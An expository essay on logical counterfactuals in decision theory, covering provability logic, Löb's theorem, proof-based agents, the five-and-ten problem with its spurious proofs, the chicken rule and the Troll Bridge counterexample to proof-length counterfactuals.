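# Reasoning from a False Premise about One's Own Action: When Logical Counterfactuals Mislead

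## Supposing that a program does what it does not do

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if an algorithm returned something other than what it does return. Such claims belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, and they become difficult to evaluate when the agent is a computer program with fixed code. If a deterministic program in a deterministic world, such as a simulation, has two possible moves, a and b, its code and input determine which one it makes. If it does a, then "the program does b" is false in the way that "7 × 8 = 54" is false, and no change in its surroundings that leaves the code and input alone could make it true. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) starts from this setting. The question of what would follow from b looks ill-defined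 because the program will select exactly one action, but a program that chooses by comparing its moves cannot choose without answering it.

"The program does b" is a false premise in this example because it ascribes to an agent an action that, as a matter of logic or near certainty, the agent does not take. Ordinary hypotheticals are easier to handle. "If the train had been late" describes a world that could have existed, and one can ask what else would have been true in it, whereas a false premise about the output of a fixed program describes no consistent world. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible premises counterpossibles, and some of them seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein mention the claim that the cryptography of the internet would fail if P = NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This claim would still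 sound right after a proof that P and NP differ, but by the rules of formal logic it would then be no better than the claim that cryptography would flourish.

### Why the decision theories need an answer

Evidential decision theory ranks each action by its expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. To evaluate an action b, the agent starts from a probability distribution over ways the world might be, conditions on the sentence "the agent does b", and computes the expected utility. The distribution must therefore define probabilities conditional on that sentence, even when the agent will certainly not do b.

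Causal decision theory, the academic standard, replaces conditioning with an intervention. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a graph represents what causes what, and the agent's action is one node in it. To evaluate b, one cuts the arrows that lead into that node, sets the node to b, and works out the effects downstream. The altered graph is consistent, but the problem returns when something else in the world runs the same program. Suppose that two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither move causes the other, so an intervention on one program does not change the other's probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the theory prescribes defection whatever p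 is. Many decision theorists accept that verdict, but the calculation gives weight to a logically impossible outcome, in which one copy defects while the other cooperates.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at independently, and its later relative functional decision theory vary the output of the algorithm instead of the action of one machine. If the algorithm returned "cooperate", both copies would cooperate and each would get 2; if it returned "defect", each would get 1; so it returns "cooperate". These theories therefore explicitly require a logical counterfactual. One could try to compute it using a graph with a node for the algorithm, but Soares and Fallenstein find that nobody knows the rule for propagating a change through such a graph. An opponent programmed to copy the agent's action 80% of the time should clearly respond when the node changes.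 It is not obvious whether an opponent who merely reasons about the agent using an imperfect model should respond too. This problem led them to try proofs instead of graphs.

### Three ways to suppose a false premise

The simplest way to read "if the agent does b, the payoff is 10" is as the material implication of elementary logic, which is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. An implication with a false premise is therefore always true. If the agent does a instead of b, then "if the agent does b, the payoff is 10" is true, and so is "if the agent does b, the payoff is minus 1000". The corresponding rule of proof is the principle of explosion, by which anything follows from a statement and its negation. An agent that knew its own move and compared options by such implications could justify any ranking of the moves it does not make.

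The second reading depends on what a particular theory leaves open. In all the cases below, that theory is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A model of PA is any structure in which these axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers form the standard model, and truth in arithmetic means truth in this model. Other models contain the ordinary numbers plus elements that cannot be reached by counting from zero. To suppose that the agent does b, one keeps only the models of PA in which it does b and checks what holds in all of them. By Gödel's completeness theorem, o holds in all of them exactly when PA proves the material implication "if the agent does b, then o".

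So although the truth of the implication was uninformative, its provability can be informative, provided that PA has models in which the antecedent holds. For an ordinary program, there are none. If a program halts after a million steps, PA can trace those steps, prove what the program returns, and refute every other answer. Restricting attention to such models is therefore informative only for agents whose behaviour PA cannot settle, chiefly agents that act on what PA does and does not prove. PA may well have models in which such an agent does b, but they are nonstandard and differ from the facts in more than the agent's move. Because that move depends on what PA proves, some statement about what PA proves must also have a different truth value in these models.

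The remaining way is to treat the false premise as a condition in a probability. The probability of o given b is the probability of "o and b" divided by the probability of b. If the agent is certain not to do b, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an extended version of their argument, grant that making the agent uncertain about its own move yields a number, but describe how that number can mislead. In their example, an agent is almost sure to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, the agent has been hit and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad. The probability is well defined, but it reflects how the agent might come to take the action, whereas the agent wanted to know what taking it would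 lead to.

### Peano Arithmetic on its own proofs

Describing what holds in those odd models of PA requires a notation for provability. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so one can code it as a number. "The number p codes a correct proof of S" is then a statement about numbers, and so is the claim that some such p exists. □S abbreviates the latter claim and means that PA proves S. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true because some number codes a short proof of 2 + 2 = 4. The sign ⊥ stands for a contradiction, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* takes to be the sentence "not 0 = 0". So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

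By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent. For example, PA does not prove that no number codes a proof of "not 0 = 0", although no number does. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that PA fails to prove even one statement would show that PA is consistent. PA therefore cannot prove of *any* statement that the statement is unprovable in PA. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a study of programs that read each other's source code before they play, gives the example of a program that always defects. PA immediately proves that the program defects, but it does not prove that there is no PA-proof that the program cooperates. Proving this requires PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. Adding the axiom that PA+1 is consistent gives PA+2, and so on up to PA+n.

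Löb's theorem (1955) states that if PA proves □S → S ("if S is provable, then S"), then PA proves S. Everything PA proves is true of the whole numbers, so □S → S is true for every S, but PA proves it only when it also proves S. The standard example answers a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Let H be a sentence stating that H itself is provable in PA. PA proves □H → H because of how H is constructed, so PA proves H, and H is true.

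Similar arguments recur among agents that reason about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the proof formally, and it can be put in words as follows. Suppose PA proves □S → S. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Reasoning inside PA, suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, since it is equivalent to L. Because PA can verify any proof of L, it is also provable that L is provable. So S is provable, and by the first assumption S is true. PA has therefore proved that if L is provable, then S. This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. PA can verify this proof, so it proves that L is provable, and S follows. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which S is ⊥. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and hence ⊥.

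Löb's theorem entered decision theory through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley where much of this work began. Patrick LaVictoire wrote a note explaining why MIRI's papers kept citing the theorem. According to his short answer in MIRI's *New report* (2015), it illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent treats its output this way when it looks for proofs about the consequences of its own action.

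### The table of levels

For statements built only from ⊥, □ and the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if), one can use a kind of truth table to find out which ones PA proves. Its rows are levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Within a row, the ordinary connectives behave as they do in any truth table. The statement □S holds at level n if S holds at every level lower than n.

Every statement of the form □S holds at level 0, because there is no lower level at which S could fail. That includes □⊥, so PA counts as inconsistent at level 0. The row still belongs in the table, because the table shows what PA leaves open and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency.

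Take the statement □¬□⊥, "PA proves that PA is consistent", and build it up column by column.

| Level | ⊥ | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ | □¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |

At level 0, □⊥ and □¬□⊥ are both true because there are no lower levels. At level 1, □⊥ is false because it requires ⊥ to hold at level 0, so PA counts as consistent. The statement □¬□⊥ is also false at level 1, because it requires ¬□⊥ to hold at level 0, and it doesn't. Both statements remain false at every higher level, since level 0 is still below. The post *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains that a boxed statement □S can change its truth value at most once as the levels increase, because once S is false at some level, □S is false at every higher level.

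A statement is true in fact if it holds at all sufficiently high levels. PA proves it if it holds at every level, and PA+n proves it if it holds at every level from n upward. The table thus shows Gödel's second theorem. The column for ¬□⊥ settles on "true" but has a "false" at level 0, so PA is consistent but does not prove its own consistency, whereas PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. The last column settles on "false", which states the same result inside the table. Theorems about provability logic, the modal logic of the box, justify these readings. The most important is Robert Solovay's 1976 result that this logic captures everything PA can prove, in these terms, about its own provability. In *On GL*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Boolos (2010) treats statements of this kind under the names of rank and trace.

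Self-reference causes no trouble in such a table as long as it occurs inside a box. Gödel's sentence G, "PA does not prove this sentence", is equivalent to ¬□G, so its value at each level depends only on its values at lower levels. At level 0, □G is true, so G is false. At level 1, □G is false because G is false at level 0, so G is true, and it remains true at every higher level. The column for ¬□⊥ has the same values, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same solution: PA proves that the self-referential sentence is equivalent to the plain statement that PA is consistent. The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin each proved in 1975, guarantees that every such definition has a solution and that the solution is unique up to provable equivalence. One can therefore compute the behaviour of a program whose move depends on what PA proves about that very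 move by working from the bottom row up, even though the program looks circular.

Each level also represents a kind of model of PA, at least for statements about provability. One way to suppose that an agent does b is to keep only the models in which it does b, which means keeping only the rows in which it does b.

### The proof-based agent

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that compares its actions using provable implications. It is the simplest form of modal UDT, which is named after updateless decision theory. The agent has a finite list of possible outcomes, a finite list of actions, and descriptions of its environment and its own code. It proceeds as follows.

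1. Sort the outcomes from best to worst, and keep the actions in a fixed order.
2. Take the best outcome, o, and go through the actions in their order.
3. For each action a, check whether PA proves "if the agent does a, then the outcome is o".
4. If PA proves it, do a and stop.
5. If no action passes the check for o, move on to the next best outcome and go through the actions again.
6. If no action passes for any outcome, do the default action, which is the first on the list.

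No computer could run this procedure, because checking that no proof exists would take forever. The agent needs an oracle, a hypothetical device that says whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define choosing the best action, not give a practical method. The advantage is that nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the environment. If a larger program contains a copy of the agent's code, even in disguised form, a proof about the outcome will have to take the copy into account.

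The fixed order in which the procedure considers actions can decide its result. Soares and Fallenstein show this by applying the procedure to another program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. The procedure looks for the best action available to that program, with Med ahead of High on its list. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so by explosion it also proves "if the program returns Med, then the outcome is 3". The procedure finds this implication while it is still searching for a way to get outcome 3, so it reports Med. If High had come first, the procedure would have given the right answer, but only by luck. In the table of levels, the program returns Low in every row, so no row shows what would follow from Med or High.

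This particular failure cannot happen when the agent analyses its own code. Soares and Fallenstein give the argument, which they credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not do b. Then PA would also prove "if the agent does b, the outcome is the best one", and the search would succeed in its first round, either at b or at an action earlier in the order. If it succeeded at b, the agent would do b, and PA would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible because PA proves only truths. If it succeeded at an earlier action c, the agent would do c, and c would bring the best outcome, again because PA proves only truths. So either the agent gets the best outcome on the list, or PA rules out none of its actions. Other agent designs get the same protection from an explicit "chicken rule", which makes an agent take any action that it proves it will not take.

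The argument shows that the agent gets the best *provably* attainable outcome, meaning the best one that PA proves will follow from one of its actions. It does not show how good that outcome is. An action may lead to an excellent outcome without PA proving that it does, and Soares and Fallenstein expect this to happen when other agents in the environment are searching for proofs about what this agent will do. In a random environment, there may also be no action that provably leads to any particular outcome.

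The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy illustrates the procedure. The outcomes in order are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the agent considers cooperating (C) before defecting (D). Both players make the same move, so C always comes with 2 and D with 1. Soares and Fallenstein describe the search informally: the agent finds no proof that either move brings 3, finds a proof that C brings 2, and cooperates. They warn in a footnote that this sort of reasoning requires care. If PA refuted one of the moves, explosion would supply a proof that the move brings 3. The levels determine whether PA refutes either move.

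| Level | First implication on the agent's list that holds at all lower levels | Move | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "if C, then 3" | C | 2 |
| 1 | "if D, then 3" | D | 1 |
| 2 | "if C, then 2" | C | 2 |
| 3 | "if C, then 2" | C | 2 |

At level 0 every implication counts as provable, so the agent stops at the first one and cooperates. At level 1 that implication has a counterexample, because the agent did C at level 0 and got 2. The next implication, "if D, then 3", has none, because the agent did not defect at level 0, so the agent defects. By level 2 this implication also has a counterexample. The search for outcome 3 therefore fails, the search for outcome 2 succeeds with C, and the agent cooperates at this and every higher level. So the agent does in fact cooperate. PA+2 proves this, but PA does not, because of the exception at level 1.

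Defection against the copy is thus a false premise that leaves exactly one row. In that row PA is consistent, as the earlier table shows, but □□⊥ holds, since □⊥ holds at level 0. Supposing that the agent defects therefore also means supposing that PA proves its own inconsistency, or equivalently that PA+1 is inconsistent. This additional assumption is strange, but it doesn't affect the conclusion here. The payoff depends only on the two moves, so "if D, then 1" is correct in this row as it would be in any other.

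Another payoff rule might depend on whether PA is consistent, or on what PA proves about the agent, and an opponent who reads the agent's code might respond to the same facts. The row in which the false premise holds would then describe a world where the payoff rules had changed along with the move. Whenever an agent reasons from a false premise, one can therefore ask which fact the supposition violates and whether the payoff depends on that fact.

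## Taking five when ten is available: proofs that make themselves true

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. No opponent reads its code, and it receives whichever amount it chooses. Yet *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a reasonable-looking program that takes the five.

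The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is x, and if it takes 10, the payoff is y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. The universe's code gives a payoff of 5 for taking 5 and 10 for taking 10, so one would expect the program to find no such proof and return 10.

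Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if it takes 10, the payoff is 0". By Löb's theorem, PA proves P if it proves □P → P, and it does:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof. Since P has x = 5 and y = 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of P is an implication with a false premise, and it is true too.
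5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. These steps rely only on the code of the agent and the universe, so PA can carry them out, and it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

This is a spurious proof. "If the agent takes 10, the payoff is 0" holds only because the agent does not take 10, and the agent does not take 10 because it has proved this sentence. The argument is circular but contains no error. PA also proves, correctly, that taking 5 pays 5 and taking 10 pays 10. Together, the two comparisons imply that the agent does not take 10, which is true. Neither further reasoning nor experience would correct the choice, because the agent never takes 10 and so never observes the payoff. *Embedded Agency* contrasts this with a person who knows that they will take the ten. They may have absurd ideas about what taking the five would involve ("I'd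 have to be blind!"), but they still rank the five lower. The agent's absurd belief is about the better option and keeps the agent from taking it.

### Where the wrong proof comes from

The program above is biased, because only a proof in favour of 5 can change what it does. An earlier post, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* by Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), describes an agent with the same bias in a separate component. Benja Fallenstein had first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this kind. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a helper program, checks that it validly shows some action to be best, and takes that action. The helper searches all possible proofs for one conclusion, that action 1 pays 5 and anything else pays at most 5. The other action would really pay 10. But if the helper finds its proof, the agent takes action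 1 and the conclusion is true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The proof is valid, so the agent's check does not reject it. Vladimir Nesov commented that the danger came from the helper rejecting ordinary proofs until it found a spurious one.

An even-handed agent would accept any proof about what the two actions pay, trying short proofs first, and take the action that came out ahead. In the plain five-and-ten problem it takes 10, because the genuine proof is very short. This success is fragile because, as Slepnev noted, adding a long computation to the branch that pays 10 lengthens the genuine proof, while the spurious proof can be written without evaluating that branch and stays about as short. If the long branch paid 0, the agent might even make the right choice because of a spurious proof. Some uncertainty about the situation does not remove the problem either, because, as *Embedded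 Agency* points out, an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can run the usual argument within that 95%.

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traced the failure to the comparison of actions. If an agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7, it will achieve that goal, because acting makes the "if" part of the proven statement true. An agent that must prove what each action yields also relies on implications about actions it will not take, and those can be vacuously true. Settling for less than the optimum does not always help. Fallenstein describes an agent that gives up a fallback action only if it can prove that another action yields more. If the fallback is taking 10, a proof that taking 10 yields 1 lets the agent take 5, which makes the statement about 10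 vacuously true.

The best-first search of modal UDT does not rely on such statements. In effect, it tries one fixed goal at a time, each a step lower than the last, and it acts on a single implication, whose premise it makes true by acting.

That protection doesn't apply when the search examines some other program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns Low. If the search outputs Med as the best action for that program, the program still returns Low, so the proof's premise that it returns Med stays false.

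*Third-person counterfactuals*, a post on judging what another agent should have done, proposes a stricter test. An action leads to an outcome only if PA proves the implication *and* does not prove that the agent avoids the action. For the program that always returns Low, this test gives no answer about Med or High. The post argues that this is reasonable because, if an agent is only a constant, nothing determines which constants in a description of the universe are calls to the agent.

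### The chicken rule

Slepnev had already published a remedy in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), crediting the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The agent has a provability oracle and follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves would follow from it. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
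3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, also known as "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proved that the agent does not take 10, the agent would take 10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA proves only truths, having the rule in the agent's code ensures that no such proof exists, and the agent never has to apply it.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves the actual payoffs from the universe's code alone. If PA also proved that taking 10 pays 0, it would prove that the agent does not take 10, because taking 10 cannot pay both 10 and 0. The chicken rule excludes such a proof, so the agent finds only the actual payoffs and takes 10.

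Slepnev's post applies the same argument to Newcomb's problem. One box always contains 1,000, and a second contains 1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box. In the post's version, the predictor runs the agent's code. PA proves that taking only the second box pays 1,000,000 and that taking both pays 1,000. The argument above shows that PA proves no other payoffs, so the agent takes only the second box.

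A best-first search contains most of this rule implicitly. If PA proved that the agent does not take an action, it would also prove, by explosion, that the action brings the best outcome. The search would find that proof in its first round and take the action, unless an action checked earlier had already passed the same test. As *Third-person counterfactuals* notes, PA may therefore prove, without contradiction, that the agent does not take one action if the other provably brings the best outcome.

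The table of levels shows how these designs differ. Each entry is the bill the agent takes, assuming that every agent has an oracle.

| Level | Program that needs a proof to take 5 | Best-first, checking 5 before 10 | Best-first, checking 10 before 5 | Chicken rule, checking 10 before 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 and above | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

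The first program takes 5 at level 0 because P, like every other statement, counts as provable there. Taking 5 makes P true at level 0, so P counts as provable at level 1, and the same happens at every higher level. The program never takes 10 at any level, so nothing contradicts the claim that taking 10 pays 0.

If the best-first agent checks 5 first, it starts by accepting "5 pays 10". It then takes 5 and receives 5, which is a counterexample, so from level 1 on it rejects that claim and accepts "10 pays 10". If it checks 10 first, it accepts "10 pays 10" at every level. PA then proves that the agent does not take 5, which is harmless because the agent already gets the best outcome on its list.

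With the explicit rule, the agent takes 10 at level 0 because everything counts as provable there, including the claim that it does not take 10. At level 1, "the agent does not take 5" counts as provable because the agent does not take 5 at any lower level, so the rule makes it take 5. From level 2 onward, neither claim counts as provable, and the agent compares the payoffs.

The last step in the argument that a best-first agent gets the best outcome it can genuinely prove is the case where PA rules out none of its actions. Let o be the best outcome that PA proves to follow from at least one action. The agent finds no proof for any better outcome, so it stops at o with some action a. It takes a, which makes the premise of "if a, then o" true, and because PA proves only truths, the agent gets o.

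### Why each search has to start at the top

Benson-Tilsen also worked out exactly when an agent without an explicit chicken rule goes wrong. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considered agents that settle on one payoff for each action and then compare them. His result holds under these conditions:

- The agent has finitely many actions, though there may be infinitely many possible payoffs.
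- The payoff depends only on the action, so any two agents that take the same action receive the same payoff.
- For each action, PA proves the implication that gives its true payoff.
- The agent has an oracle for provability in PA, so it finds a proof whenever one exists.
- For each action the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order, which is part of its code, and stores the first one that PA proves would follow. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, choosing the later action on its list in a tie.

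For any action, the agent can store only the true payoff or the first payoff it tries. If it stores a false payoff, PA proves both that payoff and the true one for the action, and therefore proves that the agent does not take the action. By explosion, PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the agent stops at the first one it tries.

The agent's choice therefore depends on only two numbers per action, its true payoff and its first-tried payoff. One action dominates another if both of its numbers are higher than the other action's first-tried payoff, with ties going to the later action. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the agent takes the only action that dominates every action with a higher true payoff and is not dominated by any action with a lower true payoff.

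In the five-and-ten problem, let 10 be the later action. Suppose the agent first tries a payoff of 5 for action 5 and a payoff of 0 for action 10. Then action 5 dominates action 10, because 5 is greater than 0, and the agent takes the five. If PA proved that the agent does not take 10, the agent would store 5 for action 5 and 0 for action 10, so it would not take 10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so, again by Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take 10. But if the agent tries 0 first for both actions, action 5 no longer dominates and the agent takes the ten, so whether trying a false payoff first for one action does harm depends on which payoff the agent tries first for the other.

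Benson-Tilsen then asked which search order works when the designer knows the actions and the possible payoffs but not which action brings which payoff. He concluded that the only way to guarantee the best result is to start the search for every action at the highest possible payoff, or at a symbol that counts as higher than any payoff. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, since a proof that the agent avoids an action would make that action look as good as possible.

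To show that nothing else works, he takes the action whose search starts lowest, A, and supposes that some possible payoff is higher than that starting point. If another action, B, really brought this higher payoff, it would dominate A, and the agent would never take A, however high A's payoff. This argument assumes that A's payoff could be higher still, which a short list of payoffs may not allow. With two actions and possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, an agent that starts at 5 for A and 10 for B also always gets the best available payoff. The uniqueness claim therefore needs a small qualification for finite lists, but starting at the top is always safe under his conditions.

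The result applies to agents that reason about what would follow from their own actions. Benson-Tilsen points out that, under his conditions, an agent could get correct answers without a chicken rule by asking instead what other programs would receive if they took each action. He does not adopt this method, because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. *Embedded Agency* similarly notes that anyone who considers plugging different agents into a problem has already divided the universe into an agent and the rest, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the universe does not start with that division.

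### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen was not fully satisfied with the chicken rule. The agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and he was unsure whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. The rule also does not extend easily to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs.

The explicit rule also has a drawback in how the agent represents the action it rejects. Suppose that an agent with this rule takes 5 in some model of PA. If it chose 5 by comparing payoffs, it must have found a payoff for 10 no higher than the one it found for 5. But the genuine payoffs are provable in every model, so at least one action would have two provable payoffs, and PA would prove that the agent does not take that action. The chicken rule would then have applied before any comparison. So the agent can take 5 only through the chicken rule, which means that in this model PA "proves"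 that it does not take 5. PA does not actually prove this. The "proof" is a nonstandard element of the model that corresponds to no finite string of symbols.

Level 1 in the last column of the table represents such models. When the agent asks what would happen if it took 5, it is considering a situation where PA has "proved" something false about the agent. This does not matter in the five-and-ten problem, because the agent gets 5 for taking 5 whatever PA proves. The chicken rule, which prevents the agent from predicting its own choice, is therefore enough for it to compare the two actions correctly. The rule does not guarantee this in a problem like Troll Bridge, where the payoff depends on whether the agent's logic is consistent.

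## Troll Bridge: a payoff that depends on the agent's logic being consistent

Troll Bridge grew out of an attempt to identify which provable consequences of a false premise would have happened if the premise had been true. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could identify them. Let φ be the premise and ψ a possible consequence. On his conjecture, if the shortest proof of "if φ, then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ would have happened if φ had been true. If the second implication has no proof, its shortest proof counts as infinitely long.

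The idea has some appeal because the sensible implication can have the shorter proof. Suppose an agent takes the ten-dollar bill after a long computation. "If it takes the five, it gets 5" has a short proof that needs only the payoff rule. "If it takes the five, it gets 0" is also provable in PA, but only by explosion, and that proof must work through the whole computation to show that the agent does not take the five. Slepnev's even-handed agent, which tried short proofs first, relied on the same difference in length.

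Garrabrant didn't define "much shorter". He claimed only a sufficient condition, so a genuine consequence might still lack a short proof. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false. After failing several times to refute it, they called it the Trolljecture.

### A theory that asserts its own consistency

Sam Eisenstat then found a counterexample, presented in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes 1, the payoff is 10"; otherwise it takes action 2. This agent is almost modal UDT. It needs only one check because action 2 pays 5, so only a proof that action 1 pays 10 could make action 1 worth taking.

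PA proves "if the agent takes 1, the payoff is 0", even though PA is consistent and one would therefore expect action 1 to have brought 10. To see why, let T be PA with the extra axiom that the agent takes action 1 and the payoff is not 0. The following argument takes place inside T.

1. The agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. By the payoff rule, it gets 10 and PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves "if the agent takes 1, the payoff is 10".
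3. PA can verify that proof and work out what the agent does on finding it. So PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. Together, steps 2 and 3 mean that PA proves "the agent takes 1 and the payoff is 10". This implies T's extra axiom, so PA proves that axiom.
5. PA is consistent, and adding something it already proves cannot make it inconsistent. So T is consistent.

T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T must be inconsistent, so PA refutes the extra axiom. In other words, PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0.

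PA does not prove the opposite implication, because it has models in which the statement "PA is inconsistent" is true. In such a model, the agent's search succeeds trivially, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and, by the same reasoning, PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat grants that someone might prefer to divide their belief between 0 and 10, but he finds it surprising that any notion of counterfactual would give 0, the less intuitive answer, with certainty.

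The example still works when both of the competing proofs exist. Eisenstat gives a version in which the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n. PA can then prove that the agent takes action 2 by tracing its whole computation, and it follows by explosion that action 1 would bring 10. But every proof of that implication is longer than n. If there were a shorter one, the agent would find it, take action 1 and really get 10. This is impossible because PA also proves that action 1 brings 0, and PA proves only truths. The misleading proof that action 1 brings 0 has a length of order log n, because it does not go through the search and only has to mention n, whose number of digits grows like log n. Letting the agent search for longer proofs therefore widens the gap between the lengths of the two proofs and makes the counterexample stronger.

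Eisenstat notes that Löb's theorem could replace Gödel's in the unbounded argument. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), following Andrew Critch, states a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches of limited length. It concerns a family of statements, one for each search limit k. If the theory can verify, for all large k, that the k-th statement is true whenever it has a proof of length at most k, then the theory proves the k-th statement for all large enough k. So arguments of this kind do not require the agent to have an oracle.

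### Supposing the action in a stronger theory

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by changing the theory to which the false premise is added. The original conjecture adds the premise to PA, which leaves open whether PA is consistent. The revision adds it to PA+N for some large N, so the axioms include the statement that PA is consistent.

This creates a difficulty that the original did not have. PA+1 proves that Eisenstat's agent takes action 2, so PA+1 together with "the agent takes 1" is inconsistent and proves everything. The revision gets information out of an inconsistent set of axioms by measuring how hard it is to prove each statement from them. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from these axioms. The valuation of φ is

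ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

The valuation of φ is close to 1 when φ has a much shorter proof than its negation. According to the revised conjecture, if N is large enough, the correct payoff for an action is the one with a high valuation.

This gives the expected answer in Eisenstat's example. That the payoff is 10 follows from the payoff rule, the premise that the agent takes 1, and the axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that the payoff is 0 requires using Gödel's second theorem to show that the agent takes 2 if PA is consistent, and then using the contradiction. If the first proof took 20 lines and the shortest proof that the payoff is *not* 10 took 980, the valuation of 10 would be 0.98.

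Valuations only partly behave like probabilities. The valuations of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" should add up to that of φ, but the post proves this only approximately, and only when φ, ψ or one of their negations has a proof much shorter than the shortest contradiction. The length k of that contradiction also limits how confident a valuation can be, since every valuation lies between 1/(k+2) and (k+1)/(k+2). The post suggests that this limit may be an advantage. A mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since refuting that premise takes a very long proof, but hardly anything about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

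The revised conjecture also applies only to an observer judging someone else's agent. The post makes no claim about an agent that chose its own actions using these valuations, and the table of levels could not describe such an agent.

According to a note added to the post, this version fails too, because of another counterexample by Eisenstat. He states it for a theory that adds to PA the principle that whatever PA proves is true, a stronger assumption than PA's consistency. The counterexample uses an arithmetical statement X that is unrelated to the agent and that this theory can neither prove nor refute quickly. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, while action b yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short PA-proof that a yields 10. It finds none, so it takes b.

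Now suppose the agent takes a. Its code implies that it found a short proof that a brings 10, and whatever PA proves is true, so a brings 10. This argument takes a few lines and works just as well when X is false and a would have brought 0. The short proof again derives the payoff from how the agent would have come to act. Even so, *Counterfactual Induction* later built counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning degrees of belief to mathematical statements.

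### The bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* turns Eisenstat's first counterexample into a story. Demski credits the results to Eisenstat and, with some doubt, the story to Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade, for a payoff of 0, or take the bridge, for a payoff of 10 if the bridge holds. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", which gives the agent −10. In the basic version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent. This is the earlier problem with rescaled payoffs. Subtracting 5 from Eisenstat's payoffs of 10, 0 and 5 and doubling the results gives 10, −10 and 0.

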